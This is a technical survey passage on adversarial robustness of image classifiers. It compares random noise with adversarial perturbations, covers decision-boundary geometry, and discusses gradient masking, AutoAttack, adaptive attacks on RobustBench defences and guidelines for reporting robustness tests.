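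Salvatore and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions occupied by the inputs that a network assigns to one class. Across CIFAR-10 models, this number fell as robust accuracy rose. But even for the most robust models it was about 250 by one method and 150 by another, compared with about 10 and 24 for natural images. The regions that networks assign to a class therefore still extend in many directions in which real images of that class don't vary.

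For a defender, the more useful number is how much longer a perturbation must be to fool the network after the defence removes the most sensitive directions. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, removing nine directions per image increased this length only a little. The defender would also have to choose those directions using an image the attacker may already have changed. A fixed list for all images avoids this problem, but Jetley and colleagues found that the shared vulnerable directions also carry much of the information that networks use to classify.

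Training a network to respond less along its sensitive directions may be more practical. Johnson and Rim did this by penalising changes in the logits associated with their seven patterns. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 15% of the image's length, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 17.54% to 60.33%. Training on 40-step PGD examples reached 76.03%.

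## Whether adversarial directions say anything about random noise

A successful attack proves that a misclassified input exists within the budget, but doesn't show how likely one is to occur by chance. Researchers disagree about how much the existence of such an input reveals about that likelihood. If the decision boundary is flat, geometry gives an exact answer, and both sides base their arguments on this case.

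### How far a random direction has to go

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance $r$ from an image. The distance to the boundary along a line at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest path is $r/|\cos\theta|$. For a random line in $d$ dimensions, $\cos\theta$ is one coordinate of a random unit vector, so $|\cos\theta|$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ and the distance is about $r\sqrt d$.

An attacker who can choose the best direction in a random subspace of $m$ dimensions does better. That direction is the shadow, or projection, of the shortest path onto the subspace. On average, $m$ of a random vector's $d$ coordinates hold a share $m/d$ of its squared length, so the cosine is about $\sqrt{m/d}$ and the attacker needs a length of

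$$r_m \approx r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image, with $d = 150{,}528$, this gives:

| Dimensions of the random subspace | Length needed, as a multiple of the boundary distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 388 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 39 |
| 1,505 (1% of all dimensions) | 10 |
| 150,528 | 1 |

DeepFool's perturbations for CaffeNet averaged 0.27% of the image's length. A typical random perturbation would have to be about as long as the image itself to have the same effect, but the shortest effective perturbation within a random 1% of the dimensions would be 2.7% of the image's length.

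The first row of the table gives a typical value, but single random directions vary widely. About one in 20 reaches the boundary within 198 times the shortest distance, and another one in 20 reaches it only after more than 6,000 times that distance. These differences average out in subspaces with 1,505 dimensions, so almost every such subspace gives a multiple close to 10.

### What curvature changes

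The formula holds only if the boundary stays nearly flat over the whole length of the perturbation. If the boundary has radius of curvature $R$, it deviates from flat by about $t^2/2R$ at a sideways distance $t$. At $t = r\sqrt{d/m}$ the deviation is $r^2 d/(2mR)$, which is small compared with $r$ only if $R$ is much larger than $rd/m$. Random perturbations reach the boundary sooner if it bends towards the image, and later or not at all if it bends away.

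Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2016 that the formula still holds approximately when the boundary bends moderately. They defined $R$ as the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where it bends most. Let $r$ be the distance to the boundary, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $m$ the number of dimensions in the random subspace. If $R$ is at least about $5rd/m$ and $m$ is large, the length needed to cross the boundary is between roughly 0.875 and 1.45 times the prediction for a flat boundary. This condition requires $R$ to be at least 500 times $r$ for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, and more than 750,000 times $r$ for a single random direction on ImageNet.

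They compared predicted and measured perturbation lengths on 1,000 images per network. When perturbations were confined to subspaces with a quarter of the input dimensions, the average ratio of measured to predicted length was between 1.00 and 1.01. With 1% of the dimensions, it was 1.04 for two ImageNet networks and 1.10 for LeNet on CIFAR-10. Even the smallest ImageNet subspaces had about 1,500 dimensions, so the comparison is weaker evidence about single random directions, along which a perturbation must be much longer to change the classification.

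The subspace need not be random either. One demonstration used a subspace containing only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, with about one dimension for every 228 input values. Adding an invisible combination of these words to an image made a network classify it as a pineapple.

### Classifiers that look stable

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared attacks and noise on the same images. They moved each image along its loss gradient until the classifier's answer changed, then tried 2,000 random perturbations, each up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the successful attack. They counted an image as sensitive to noise if at least one of these perturbations changed the answer.

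| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Of these, sensitive to noise at 2 times the length | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

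(The first three rows are medians over tasks with two classes each.)

They also proved that if the noise is up to $k$ times as long as the distance to a flat boundary, a random sample crosses it with probability at most

$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

At $k = 10$ this probability is one in ten million for CIFAR-10 and less than $10^{-328}$ for ImageNet, so 2,000 samples should almost never have included an error. There were more errors than that partly because one gradient direction rarely gives the shortest perturbation. If the boundary around a CIFAR-10 image were 1.7 times closer than the attack indicated, about one noise sample in 2,000 would cross it. For the same rate on ImageNet, the attack's perturbation would have to be about 12 times longer than necessary, so curvature probably contributes there. The noise could also push pixel values outside their valid range,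 which the researchers did not prevent.

Sutton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A classifier is deterministically stable at an image if no perturbation up to a given length changes the predicted class, and probabilistically stable if only a very small share of such perturbations do. In high dimensions, a classifier can easily be probabilistically stable without being deterministically stable.

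This requires a margin between the images and the boundary. In their simplest model, each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are 0.1 apart, and a flat boundary runs midway between them. The balls overlap, but in many dimensions nearly every point is on the correct side of the boundary and about 0.05 from it. With 150,528 dimensions, random noise of length 2.5 causes an error with probability at most about two in ten million, while a perturbation of length 0.06 directly towards the boundary almost always causes one.

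If the classes are instead two halves of one ball, touching along the boundary, the typical distance to the boundary shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, and so does the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary. Noise as long as the ball's radius then changes about a quarter of the classifications, however many dimensions there are. Random noise can therefore fail to reveal adversarial perturbations when typical images stay a fixed distance from the boundary as the dimension grows, even if that distance is small.

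### Errors in noise that predict nearby errors

The same geometry also works in reverse. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the share $\mu$ of noisy copies that a network misclassifies. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each input value and the boundary is flat, the nearest error is at distance

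$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 5.54 on CIFAR-10, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. On a 224 by 224 colour image, it would be 167 times closer. Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples this close should not surprise us, because the networks' error rates in noise already imply them.

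They tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat decision boundary. An adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were somewhat further away than predicted.

These results fit those of Sutton and colleagues once we compare the noise levels. For a flat boundary, the error rate in noise that is $k$ times as long as the boundary distance is about $\Phi(-\sqrt d/k)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a value:

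| Noise length as a multiple of the boundary distance | Error rate, CIFAR-10 size | Error rate, ImageNet size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 67 million | practically zero |
| 25 | 1.3% | practically zero |
| 50 | 13% | practically zero |
| 100 | 29% | 0.005% |
| 200 | 39% | 2.6% |

Sutton and colleagues tested random noise only up to 10 times the attack's length, where a flat decision boundary gives almost no errors. Ford and colleagues increased the noise until errors appeared.

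Part of their argument holds even if the boundary is curved. For any classifier with error rate $\mu$ in Gaussian noise, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and the five networks they measured came close to it. To make that median distance 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.1$, a network would have to misclassify fewer than three noisy images in ten million. Real networks make far more errors. One that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

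If a network makes frequent errors in noise, the theorem guarantees that most noisy images lie close to an error. The converse doesn't hold, because a thin region of errors near an image can be enough for an attack yet take up so little volume that random noise rarely lands in it. Ford and colleagues found one such departure from the flat-boundary picture in an MNIST network, where adversarial training improved robustness to small perturbations but not to noise.

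The two groups also report different effects from training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved adversarial robustness. In the nine CIFAR-10 tasks for which Sutton and colleagues list results, adding noise of up to the full pixel range lowered average test accuracy from 93.3% to 84.1%, while the share of correctly classified images vulnerable to attack stayed at about 90%. But they counted any attack up to length 5, a generous limit for CIFAR-10, so they could have missed a modest increase in the distance to the boundary.

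Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a larger benefit on a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. Restricting attacks to realistic images removed 90% of adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The network's ordinary test errors lay near the true border between classes, whereas attacks on the network trained without noise found errors almost everywhere. So adversarial errors may be closely related to errors on noisy images but not much like errors on clean ones.

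### Noise that leans towards an attack

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measured how much of an attack's success remains when noise replaces most of its direction. Let $v$ be the attack's direction, scaled to length one. The test draws a random vector

$$\xi = \kappa v + z,$$

where each value of $z$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. It then rescales $\xi$ to the length of the original perturbation, adds it to the image and checks the answer. At $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary noise, and as $\kappa$ grows the samples approach the attack itself. Repeating it 256 times per image gives an error rate for each value of $\kappa$.

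Since $z$ has a length of about $\sqrt d$, the cosine between a sample and the attack's direction is about

$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{d+\kappa^2}}.$$

On ImageNet, $\kappa = 20$ gives a cosine of 0.05, or an angle of 87 degrees. Rossolini uses $d^{1/4}$ as a reference strength, which is 19.7 for ImageNet and about 7 for CIFAR-10.

Rossolini designed a directional noisy attack (DN) to find perturbations that still work in this range. At each of ten steps, it averages the loss gradient over ten noisy copies of the image. The noise has no preferred direction at the first step, and afterwards is biased towards the current perturbation with $\kappa = 100$. Like the momentum attack, DN also keeps a running sum of gradients.

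The results for a ResNet-50, on images from a sample of 2,000 ImageNet photographs with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, were:

| Attack | Success at full strength | Error rate at the reference strength | $\kappa$ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |
| FGSM (one step) | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 100% | 11.8% | 37 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 |
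| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |

Samples have to come within about 67 degrees of the direction found by 20-step PGD before a quarter of them cause errors, but only within 85 degrees of the FGSM direction. DN, FGSM and 20-step PGD ranked in the same order on the three other ImageNet networks. On a vision transformer, FGSM fooled only 70.1% of images at full strength, yet its error rate at the reference strength was 8.1%, compared with 1.9% for 20-step PGD.

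The l-infinity figures partly reflect differences in perturbation length. Rescaling makes the largest change in each sample equal to the budget, so at low $\kappa$ a typical value changes by only about 1.7/255, whereas FGSM changes every value by 8/255. But Rossolini found the same ranking under an l2 budget of 2, which avoids this problem, with error rates at the reference strength of 26.6% for DN, 20.0% for FGSM and 6.9% for 20-step PGD.

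None of these rates is the probability of an accidental error. In units of $\kappa$, the component of ordinary noise along $v$ has a standard deviation of 1, so a component as large as $\kappa = 20$ would occur by chance with a probability below $10^{-88}$. An angle of 87 degrees to $v$ is extremely unusual for random noise in 150,528 dimensions, even though it is close to a right angle. Rossolini presents the reference strength as a convenient point of comparison. Images that failed often at $\kappa = 2$ were largely those that failed often in ordinary noise, but the match weakened as $\kappa$ rose and was declining quickly around the reference strength.

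A low rate doesn't prove that the region of error is thin either. If an attack is ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary, half of the samples cross the boundary at $\kappa = 39$ and almost none do at $\kappa = 20$. Comparing attacks of equal length is more informative.

### Why the weaker attack finds the broader region

At $\kappa = 20$, a sample moves only 5% of its length along the attack's direction $v$. If $g$ is the loss gradient and $\varepsilon$ the sample's length, this raises the loss by about $0.05\,\varepsilon\, g\cdot v$. FGSM computes its direction from the gradient at the original image, so $g\cdot v$ is large. PGD searches for a point where the loss is high after a full-length perturbation, and the direction to that point may align poorly with the gradient at the original image. Its objective also doesn't favor points surrounded by other errors.

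The same reversal occurs in the earlier two-input model, where following a fixed direction failed. A step of 0.03 along the starting gradient lowers the lead by 0.058, while an equally long step towards the nearest point on the boundary lowers it by only 0.045. But only the second direction ever reaches the boundary, at a distance of 0.58.

This probably explains most of the order in Rossolini's table. The momentum attack keeps early gradients in its running sum, so it stays closer to the starting direction than PGD does. DN averages gradients at noisy images, which is where the test measures errors. But DN's advantage over FGSM is modest, given that it computes 100 gradients per image instead of one.

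### Opponents and accidents

People use attacks both to model an opponent and to estimate how often random noise causes errors. An opponent needs only one misclassified input and will search for it, so it doesn't help that such inputs are rare in random noise. Against an opponent, the relevant figure is PGD's 100% success rate, not the 3.1%. Errors in noise still matter for security, because they imply that other errors lie closer to the original input. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken and found that none improved accuracy in noise, so a noise test is an easy way to catch some defences that only make gradients useless to an attacker.

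For accidents such as sensor noise, the relevant figure is the error rate under likely disturbances. An attack that succeeds on nearly every image doesn't identify which images are at risk from such accidents. Testing random samples of noise measures the risk directly, but detecting rare failures requires many samples. If 2,000 samples produce no error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. Rossolini tried up to 700,000 samples per image, and the share of images with at least one error stayed well below the attacks' success rates except at large budgets.

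The network's confidence may help predict accidental errors, but it is a poor guide to what an adversary can do. At $\kappa = 5$, most of the images with high error rates were ones the network had classified with low confidence before any noise was added. At $\kappa = 50$, many high-confidence images had high error rates too.

Random noise is also only one kind of accidental image corruption. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate on images with noise or blur, but less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the normally trained network.

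## Measuring robustness with fixed and free directions

The relevant measure of robustness against an attacker is the distance from each image to its nearest decision boundary, or the share of images for which that distance exceeds the perturbation budget. Nobody can compute either figure exactly for a large image classifier, but attacks give upper bounds and proofs give lower bounds.

### Upper and lower bounds

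The boundary distance is the shortest distance over all directions, so the distance along any single direction is an upper bound on it. Robust accuracy works in a similar way. An attack that changes the predicted class proves that the image is vulnerable, but an attack that fails proves nothing. The images that survive are a mixture of robust ones and ones that a better attack would fool. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the class, and an image can be robust even if nobody has found such a proof. For any network and budget,

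$$A_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; A_{\text{true}} \;\le\; A_{\text{several attacks}} \;\le\; A_{\text{one of them}},$$

where each $A$ is a robust accuracy, and the figure for several attacks counts an image as robust only if all of them fail on it.

The bounds fall in the same order for the earlier two-input model, whose lead is $1 - 2u + 2u^2 - 3uv$. Within a distance of 0.28 of the starting point, the gradient's length never exceeds 3.51, so the lead can fall by at most 0.98 from its initial value of 1, which certifies a distance of 0.28. The true boundary distance is 0.58, and the free-direction path reached the boundary at 0.60. The fixed direction never reached it, so a fixed-direction test would rate this input as safe at every budget.

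For a few real networks, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy nearly meet. RobustBench lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network trained for provable robustness at 8/255. The network is provably robust on 32.24% of the test images and still classifies 32.64% correctly under attack, so only about 40 images in 10,000 are undecided. Training for provable robustness lowers its clean accuracy to 44.73%. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% and reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its creators had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%, which was therefore 2.4 to 3.1 points too high.

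Certificates also depend on correct software. A recent benchmark exposed bugs in three established verification programs, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness.

Most networks have no useful certificate, so any error in their measured robustness is an overestimate. A fixed-direction test adds to this error because it searches only one ray per image. For example, the networks that collapsed during FGSM training were still robust to FGSM but not to PGD.

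### The Noise Sensitivity Score

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a way to predict how far an image can move along a fixed direction before its class changes. Their Noise Sensitivity Score divides the gap to a rival class by the rate at which the attack closes it, then takes the smallest result over all rivals. In terms of logits, with correct class $y$ and attack direction $V$,

$$\text{NSS} = \min_{k \ne y} \frac{f_y - f_k}{r_k}, \qquad r_k = \frac{(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y)\cdot V}{\|V\|_2}.$$

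This is like dividing a distance by a speed. If $r_k$ is negative, the attack is widening the gap, and that class gets a fixed maximum score of 100. (Agarwal and colleagues use error values, where the lowest wins, instead of logits. If the errors are cross-entropies, the gaps are the same.)

When the boundary is flat, the score is exactly the distance along the ray, $m/(\|w\|_2\cos\theta)$. When the boundary bends, the score can be wrong in either direction, because it is a prediction and doesn't check whether the class changes. In the two-input model, the lead starts at 1 and falls at a rate of 2 along $u$, so the score predicts a crossing at 0.5. The ray never crosses. Agarwal and colleagues also allow the score to start from a point that an earlier, unsuccessful attack has reached, which gives different predictions:

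| Starting point on the ray | Lead | Closing rate | Score | Predicted crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u = 0$ | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | $u = 0.5$ |
| $u = 0.25$ | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 | $u = 0.875$ |
| $u = 0.4$ | 0.52 | 0.4 | 1.3 | $u = 1.7$ |
| $u = 0.6$ | 0.52 | −0.4 | 100 | none |

The last prediction is correct for the ray but misleading about the model. The point $(0.6, 0)$ has the maximum score, yet a step of 0.29 along $v$ reaches the boundary.

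Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the score becomes less accurate at large noise levels. They suggest splitting the perturbation into small steps and averaging the rates. With enough steps, this amounts to tracking the lead along the ray. It would correct the first prediction in the table but still not detect the route along $v$.

Their experiments mostly avoid the problem because the perturbations are so small. They scored the images that a network still classified correctly after a weak fixed-direction attack, then lengthened the attack. The longer attack fooled mainly the images with low scores. On CIFAR and ImageNet, the largest noise level was 0.75/256, less than a tenth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Fooled and surviving images were already less cleanly separated at that level than at lower ones.

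### From image scores to a dataset score

To compare whole networks, Agarwal and colleagues took the scores below 5 and computed their skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is:

$$\gamma = \frac{\sqrt{n(n-1)}}{n-2}\cdot\frac{\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^3}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^{3/2}}.$$

Here $x_i$ are the $n$ scores and $\bar x$ is their average. The skewness is high when most scores crowd near the bottom and a few stretch far upwards, so a higher value should mean a more vulnerable network. The results for the raw-gradient attack on two datasets were:

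| Dataset | Network | Error, lowest noise | Error, highest noise | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 86.83% | 94.35% | 1.21 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 70.63% | 85.23% | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 66.62% | 81.04% | 0.56 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 64.40% | 73.95% | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 58.18% | 78.88% | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 47.19% | 65.49% | 2.67 |
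| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | 47.84% | 64.83% | 2.52 |

Within each dataset, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, skewness ranks the networks in the same order as their error rates at the highest noise level, for both FGSM and the raw gradient. The error rate at the lowest noise level is a slightly worse guide because it reverses the order of ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on both CIFAR datasets, though the two networks never differ by more than 1.5 points at that level.

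When networks are compared across datasets, their ranking by skewness does not match their ranking by error rate. VGG-19 on ImageNet has a much higher error rate than DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, but its skewness is little more than a third as large. At the lowest noise level, every ImageNet network in the table has a higher error rate and a lower skewness than every CIFAR-100 network. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the skewness is not biased towards any dataset.

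One reason for the failure is that skewness measures the shape of a distribution and ignores its scale. If every score shrinks tenfold, the skewness changes only because more scores fall below the cut-off of 5. Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution. An average of 5 before the cut-off gives a skewness of 0.34, and an average of 1 gives 1.50. But averages of 0.1 and 0.01 both give 2.00, even though the images are ten times closer to a class change in the second case.

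The cut-off also depends on the dataset. The score measures l2 length, so for FGSM a score of 5 means changing each value by 0.09 on a CIFAR image but only 0.013 on a 224 by 224 colour image. The skewness may therefore be useful for ranking networks on one dataset under one attack, but it can't replace robust accuracy. Durgule's comparison of attack paths had a similar limit, since straighter paths did not indicate which network was more robust.

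### Gradient masking

A free-direction attack can also overstate robustness if the defence causes gradient masking. The perturbations that fool the network still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. The gradients failed in three ways, and each needed a different repair:

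- Some defences include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real step forwards but uses a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If the step barely changes the image, the substitute can simply be "no change". This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
- Others transform the image at random, so a single gradient reflects one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
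- Others run a long optimisation on the image before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back. The attacker searches over a different set of variables that avoids the long calculation.

With these repairs, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, reducing four of them to 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two other defences, which did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

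The same paper lists five signs of masking. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) presents a defence and checks it against each of them, using a CIFAR-style budget of 8/255 unless stated:

| Sign of masking | Result for *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Absent: 76.81% accuracy after one PGD step, 44.83% after 40 |
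| Attacks without the network's gradient beat attacks with it | Absent: 70.13% under PGD perturbations from another network |
| An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correct | Absent: 0% accuracy |
| Random samples find errors that gradient attacks missed | Absent: none in 100,000 samples |
| A larger budget doesn't help | Absent: 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |

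The PGD accuracy can still be too high when a network passes all five checks. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 39.43%, more than five points below the 40-step result. The random-sampling check is especially weak. On a CIFAR-sized image, even noise ten times as long as the distance to a flat decision boundary crosses it only about once in 67 million samples. A search of 100,000 samples would therefore almost certainly find no adversarial example, whether or not the defence masks its gradients.

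The first sign catches masking that stops iterative attacks, but masking can also stop one-step attacks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another warning sign, a large gap between a reasonable one-step attack and stronger attacks. Such a gap means that the gradient at the original image points in a poor direction. Networks that have collapsed under FGSM training show this gap. The 32-point gap in the table is harder to interpret, since one step of PGD often covers only a fraction of the budget. A full-length FGSM step would be a better comparison.

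Testing an attack with an unlimited budget is a useful check because the attacker can replace the image with any other. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on voting systems, reports that a momentum attack left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy even though it could change every pixel by the full 255/255. On another version of the network, FGSM reduced accuracy to 0% but the iterative attacks did not. The paper attributes these attack failures to the cross-entropy loss.

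### What AutoAttack guards against

Cross-entropy can fail even when nobody has tried to hide the gradient. Multiplying every logit of a network by 1,000 doesn't change its predictions, but it turns a lead of 5 into a lead of 5,000, and the computer rounds the other classes' probabilities to zero. The gradient of the loss is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid this and other common failures without anyone having to tune it. It combines four attacks:

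- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD with cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. After 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 steps, it checks its progress. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This guards against steps that are too long or too short.
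- **APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, which guards against badly scaled logits. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- **FAB** looks for the shortest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes, treating the boundary as locally flat, much as DeepFool does. Because it uses the logits' gradients and has no fixed budget, it can succeed where maximising a loss fails.
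- **Square Attack** changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

In its simplest form, the loss in APGD-DLR is

$$-\frac{f_y - \max_{k\ne y} f_k}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}},$$

where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. For 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000 it is still −0.5. Dividing by the gap to the second-largest logit instead would give −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving nothing to maximise.

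The four attacks can give very different results on the same network. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031:

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Network by Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
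| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |

FAB found no errors in the k-Winners-Take-All network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. On that network, the random search did better than every gradient attack, which is one sign of masking. On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other.

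Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from PGD with 180 restarts.

Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adjusting the step size did. Averaged over 43 networks, accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD attack with cross-entropy. Automatic step sizes reduced this to 54.00%, and switching to the new loss as well reduced it to 48.53%.

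Combining attacks also helps because they succeed on different images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) limits how many pixels an attacker may change instead of how much each one changes. On CIFAR-10, its attack fooled networks on 455 test cases that the usual ensemble for that setting missed, but it missed 263 that the ensemble found. Using both would give a lower robust accuracy than using either alone. On adversarially trained networks with reliable gradients, the extra attacks may add nothing. Pan found that FAB and Square Attack failed on every image where the two APGD attacks had failed.

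AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test. Talluri describes a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. It was designed for losses in which one term's gradient dominates another's.

### Attacks adapted to one defence

A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness that is obvious to someone who has studied the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen defences. The researchers read each defence's paper and code, listed reasons it might fail, and designed an attack around them. This process can't be standardised, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, but it also accepts adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

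The difference affects the top of the leaderboard. As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The 75.28% that Bunzel lists as the highest figure belongs to the same network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's features. An attack that uses BPDA to get around this operation lowers the figure to 73.10%. Three other entries follow the same pattern:

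| Addition to an existing network | Dataset | Without the addition | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

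Each addition seemed to improve robustness by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but every gain disappeared under an adapted attack. The figures are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that the additions did harm. For the Neural ODE block, which passes the features through a differential equation, the adapted attack reused perturbations computed on the network without the block.

On ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255, the highest accuracy Bunzel reports under AutoAttack is 62.12%, for MeanSparse on a Swin-L transformer. Its clean accuracy is 78.80%. Wang, listing leaderboard positions in June 2026, ranks a different Swin-L entry first.

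### The accuracy cost of robustness

Robust accuracy also needs to be compared with what the network would have achieved without the defence. Bunzel collected these comparisons for 186 RobustBench models in *VanillaBench*. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy in robust models, in percentage points, first against ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, then against exact matches only. The last column compares the ten most robust models with the best ordinary classifier.

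| Setting | Robust models | Same or similar architecture | Exact matches only | Ten most robust, against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The exact matches are the fairest comparison, but only ten of the CIFAR-100 models and nine of the l2 models have one. For the rest, Bunzel used a related architecture, which can hide some of the accuracy lost in making a model robust. One l2 model appears 0.17 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but it is a WideResNet-70-16 and the counterpart is a much shallower WideResNet-40-8. Many robust models also trained on millions of synthetic images that the ordinary networks did not use, so the loss for equal training data may be larger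 than the table shows.

### Reporting a robustness test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote their guidelines because other researchers quickly broke most proposed defences. Their checklist, which *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers item by item in an appendix, asks for a precise threat model, clean accuracy, varied attacks and evidence that the attacks have converged. Together with the failures above, it suggests the following procedure for a test that compares fixed and free directions:

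1. State the norm, the budget, the pixel scale and the number of test images. Small differences matter when models are close. Several RobustBench entries use 0.031 instead of 8/255, and Wang's use of a quarter of the CIFAR test images raised accuracies by about half a point over the leaderboard's.
2. Report clean accuracy next to that of an ordinary network with the same architecture and training data.
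3. Run a one-step attack in the right direction for the norm, at several lengths up to the budget. Testing only the full length can miss a collapsed network that fails at shorter ones.
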